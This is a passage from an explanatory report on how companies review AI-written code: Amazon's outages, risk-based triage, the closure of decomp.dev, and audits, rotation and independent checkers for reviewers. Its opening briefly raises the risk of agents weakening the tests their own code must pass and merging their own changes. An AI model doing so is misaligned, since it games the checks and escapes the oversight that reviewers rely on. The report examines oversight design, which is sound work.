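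The appendix also requires "appropriate review and approval" before AI-generated settings for testing and releasing software take effect, but it does not specify who should review them. Such review would help prevent an agent from weakening the tests that its own code has to pass. OpenAI's arrangement would break the rule against self-approval, because its agents often merge their own changes. The agents also write the testing system's settings.

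### What Amazon did after its outages

In March 2026, Amazon was reported to have started requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The *Financial Times* had obtained an internal email and a briefing about recent outages on Amazon's shopping site. The briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. In one outage that month, customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

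Amazon denied most of this, calling reports of new approval requirements false and saying that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It said only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. However, the *Financial Times* had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. Someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the later version, according to Fortune (2026).

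Both accounts of the approval rule may be true, because the email was about what managers planned to introduce and Amazon's denial was about what it actually required. Managers could have proposed the rule and then dropped it, but Amazon has not confirmed that. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon ever used senior sign-off, and there are no results to judge it by.

Such a rule could overload senior engineers. If one of them approved changes for four colleagues who each opened 44 PRs a month, the average at the company with the doubling order, she would have 176 PRs to approve each month, or about eight every working day, as well as her own work.

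It might also fail to address the cause of the trouble. Amazon said the incident with the AI tool happened because its systems had let one engineering team's mistake spread too far. It similarly blamed an earlier disruption of its cloud service on an error in setting up access controls, GeekWire reports. If Amazon is right about both, limiting the damage that one mistake can do might help more than another approval.

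### Matching the check to the risk

Companies can use different arrangements for different code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, recommends deciding how closely to check a change based on how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A change to a simple setting might need only a linter and a glance. A change to payments would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person responsible for that system.

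In the illustration from Meta described earlier, the riskiest 10% of PRs caused 60% of incidents. If reviewers have time to read only 10 out of every 100 PRs carefully, choosing the riskiest ten would cover 60% of the changes that cause incidents, compared with about 10% if they chose at random.

Sorting by risk could also help reviewers stay alert. They would see faults more often among the riskiest PRs, and the research on rare targets suggests they would then miss a smaller share of those faults. Nobody has tested this with code reviewers. The sorting also leaves 40% of the incident-causing changes in the group that people read quickly or not at all.

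The sorting can also be wrong. The hotel's fix changes a single calculation and might look harmless, but its effect on refunds depends on code elsewhere. Osmani has AI agents sort incoming PRs by risk, then spends a few minutes confirming the ones they label safe and reads the dangerous ones carefully. Osmani makes every merge decision personally, but a dangerous change that the agents label safe would get only those few minutes of review.

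Meta has tried this approach on a large scale with RADAR, but the system's low incident rate may largely reflect how safe its PRs already were. Osmani's advice is based on experience and other people's figures, not on a comparison of teams that did and did not sort their PRs.

Some evidence supports using different AI reviewers on risky code. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by just one tool and none by all four. The low overlap may mean that the tools find different faults, but false alarms would also seldom overlap. The figures don't show how many faults all four tools missed.

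Someone working alone may do best with very little review. Osmani cites Kun Chen, an experienced engineer who produces about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans and runs an automatic check before merging. This works partly because Chen knows what every change is for. Osmani advises against copying the method in a large team, where colleagues would have to maintain code they had not planned.

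### When automatic checking was enough

People who check AI-written code usually have to decide what counts as correct, but video game decompilation largely avoids this problem. Decompilation means rebuilding a program's source code from the finished program, which fans do to study old games, modify them or run them on new machines. According to decomp.me's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the rebuilt code in a "matching" project must produce exactly the same machine instructions as the original. A computer can check this without human judgement.

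The website decomp.dev, created in 2024, showed volunteers' progress in decompiling dozens of games. Each game had a meter that rose towards 100% as they matched more of its code, according to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*. In October 2026 the site's founder, Luke Street, announced that it was closing.

Street objected to how some people used AI, not to errors in its code, and wrote that AI could speed up the work significantly with guidance and human review. Some people copied projects that volunteers were still working on and "finished" them with AI, sometimes against the volunteers' wishes. Others raced to release barely working versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling. Street had designed the meters to motivate people when every fraction of a percent took effort, but now called the result a "hollow numbers game", as Koebler (2026)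 reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

The meters also didn't measure understanding, which was much of the purpose. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes Street's explanation that decompilation was mainly research by people who wanted to understand how the games worked. Matching code proves that the instructions are identical, but not that anyone understands them, because code can match perfectly even if every variable has a meaningless name.

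This is one founder's account, and VGC describes the community as divided over AI. Volunteers on a hobby project may stop when the work is no longer enjoyable or useful to them, whereas a company still needs the software. But companies rely on review to spread knowledge too, so even a perfect automatic check would not fully replace it. Street's complaint also supports the earlier point about control, since volunteers resented other people taking over their work more than they resented the tools.

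### Rotation, audits and independent checkers

If people keep reviewing code, companies need ways to keep them attentive and skilled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It recommends several remedies, based largely on research about other kinds of automation, but does not test them on code reviewers.

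One remedy is rotation, in which people alternate between tasks, or do the same task sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Airports already limit how long screeners watch X-ray images, but for code review, rotation is still only a proposal. It would probably help most by giving reviewers time to write code and keep their skills. Moving them between unfamiliar codebases could make review worse, because people who know the files give better feedback.

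Another approach is to audit past approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less often. A long run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness. If 99% of PRs are sound, a perfect reviewer has about a 60% chance of approving 50 in a row (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). If 95% are sound, the chance is about 8%.

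A better audit would have experts recheck a random sample of approved PRs, though this takes considerable work. If they recheck 30 and find no serious fault, as many as 10% of all approved PRs could still have one, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 2%, they would have to recheck about 150 and find none.

Audits can also change reviewers' behaviour for the worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results in performance evaluations, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that 50 approvals in a row trigger an audit could avoid one by objecting to something trivial in the 49th PR. Regular audits of human approvals are still mostly a proposal. So are planted errors in code review, although airports have long used the technique.

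Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person checking the work should not benefit from its approval. Ordinary peer review partly achieves this, so teams have used it for decades. Yet in the public repositories described earlier, only about a quarter of agent PRs had a review involving someone other than the person who invoked the agent. StrongDM applied a similar idea to machines by keeping scenarios from the agents that write the code.

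Even a colleague can have a reason to approve. At the company with the doubling order, managers measured engineers by merged PRs, so everyone benefited from quick approvals. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and reward good oversight instead. But a reviewer with no stake in the project may also know little about it. None of the studies described so far compared how many faults reviewers found with and without a stake in approval.

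### Making authors supply evidence

Of these remedies, asking authors for evidence has the most support from reviewers. Osmani would refuse to review a change without a statement of its purpose, the test results, proof that someone had run the code, and a diff of manageable size. The author can usually provide these with less effort than the reviewer would need to reconstruct them.

Agents are making some of this evidence easy to produce. At OpenAI, Codex can record a video of a bug, fix it, and record a second video of the corrected program. The videos can save a reviewer from reproducing the problem, but they cover only the case recorded. For example, a video of a successful hotel booking would not show that the guest paid twice.

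Many projects already require authors to check and explain their work, but how this affects faults is unknown. Good practices may also not be enough when the amount of code grows quickly. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high AI use. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, and teams with mature engineering practices did no better than others.

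Those figures contrast with the flat revert rate at the company with the doubling order, but incidents and reverts measure different things. Osmani also points out that Faros sells products in this market. A company could get clearer evidence by requiring PR authors to supply a test of the riskiest case for a random selection of PRs, then comparing how many faults reviewers find and how long they take with and without the requirement.
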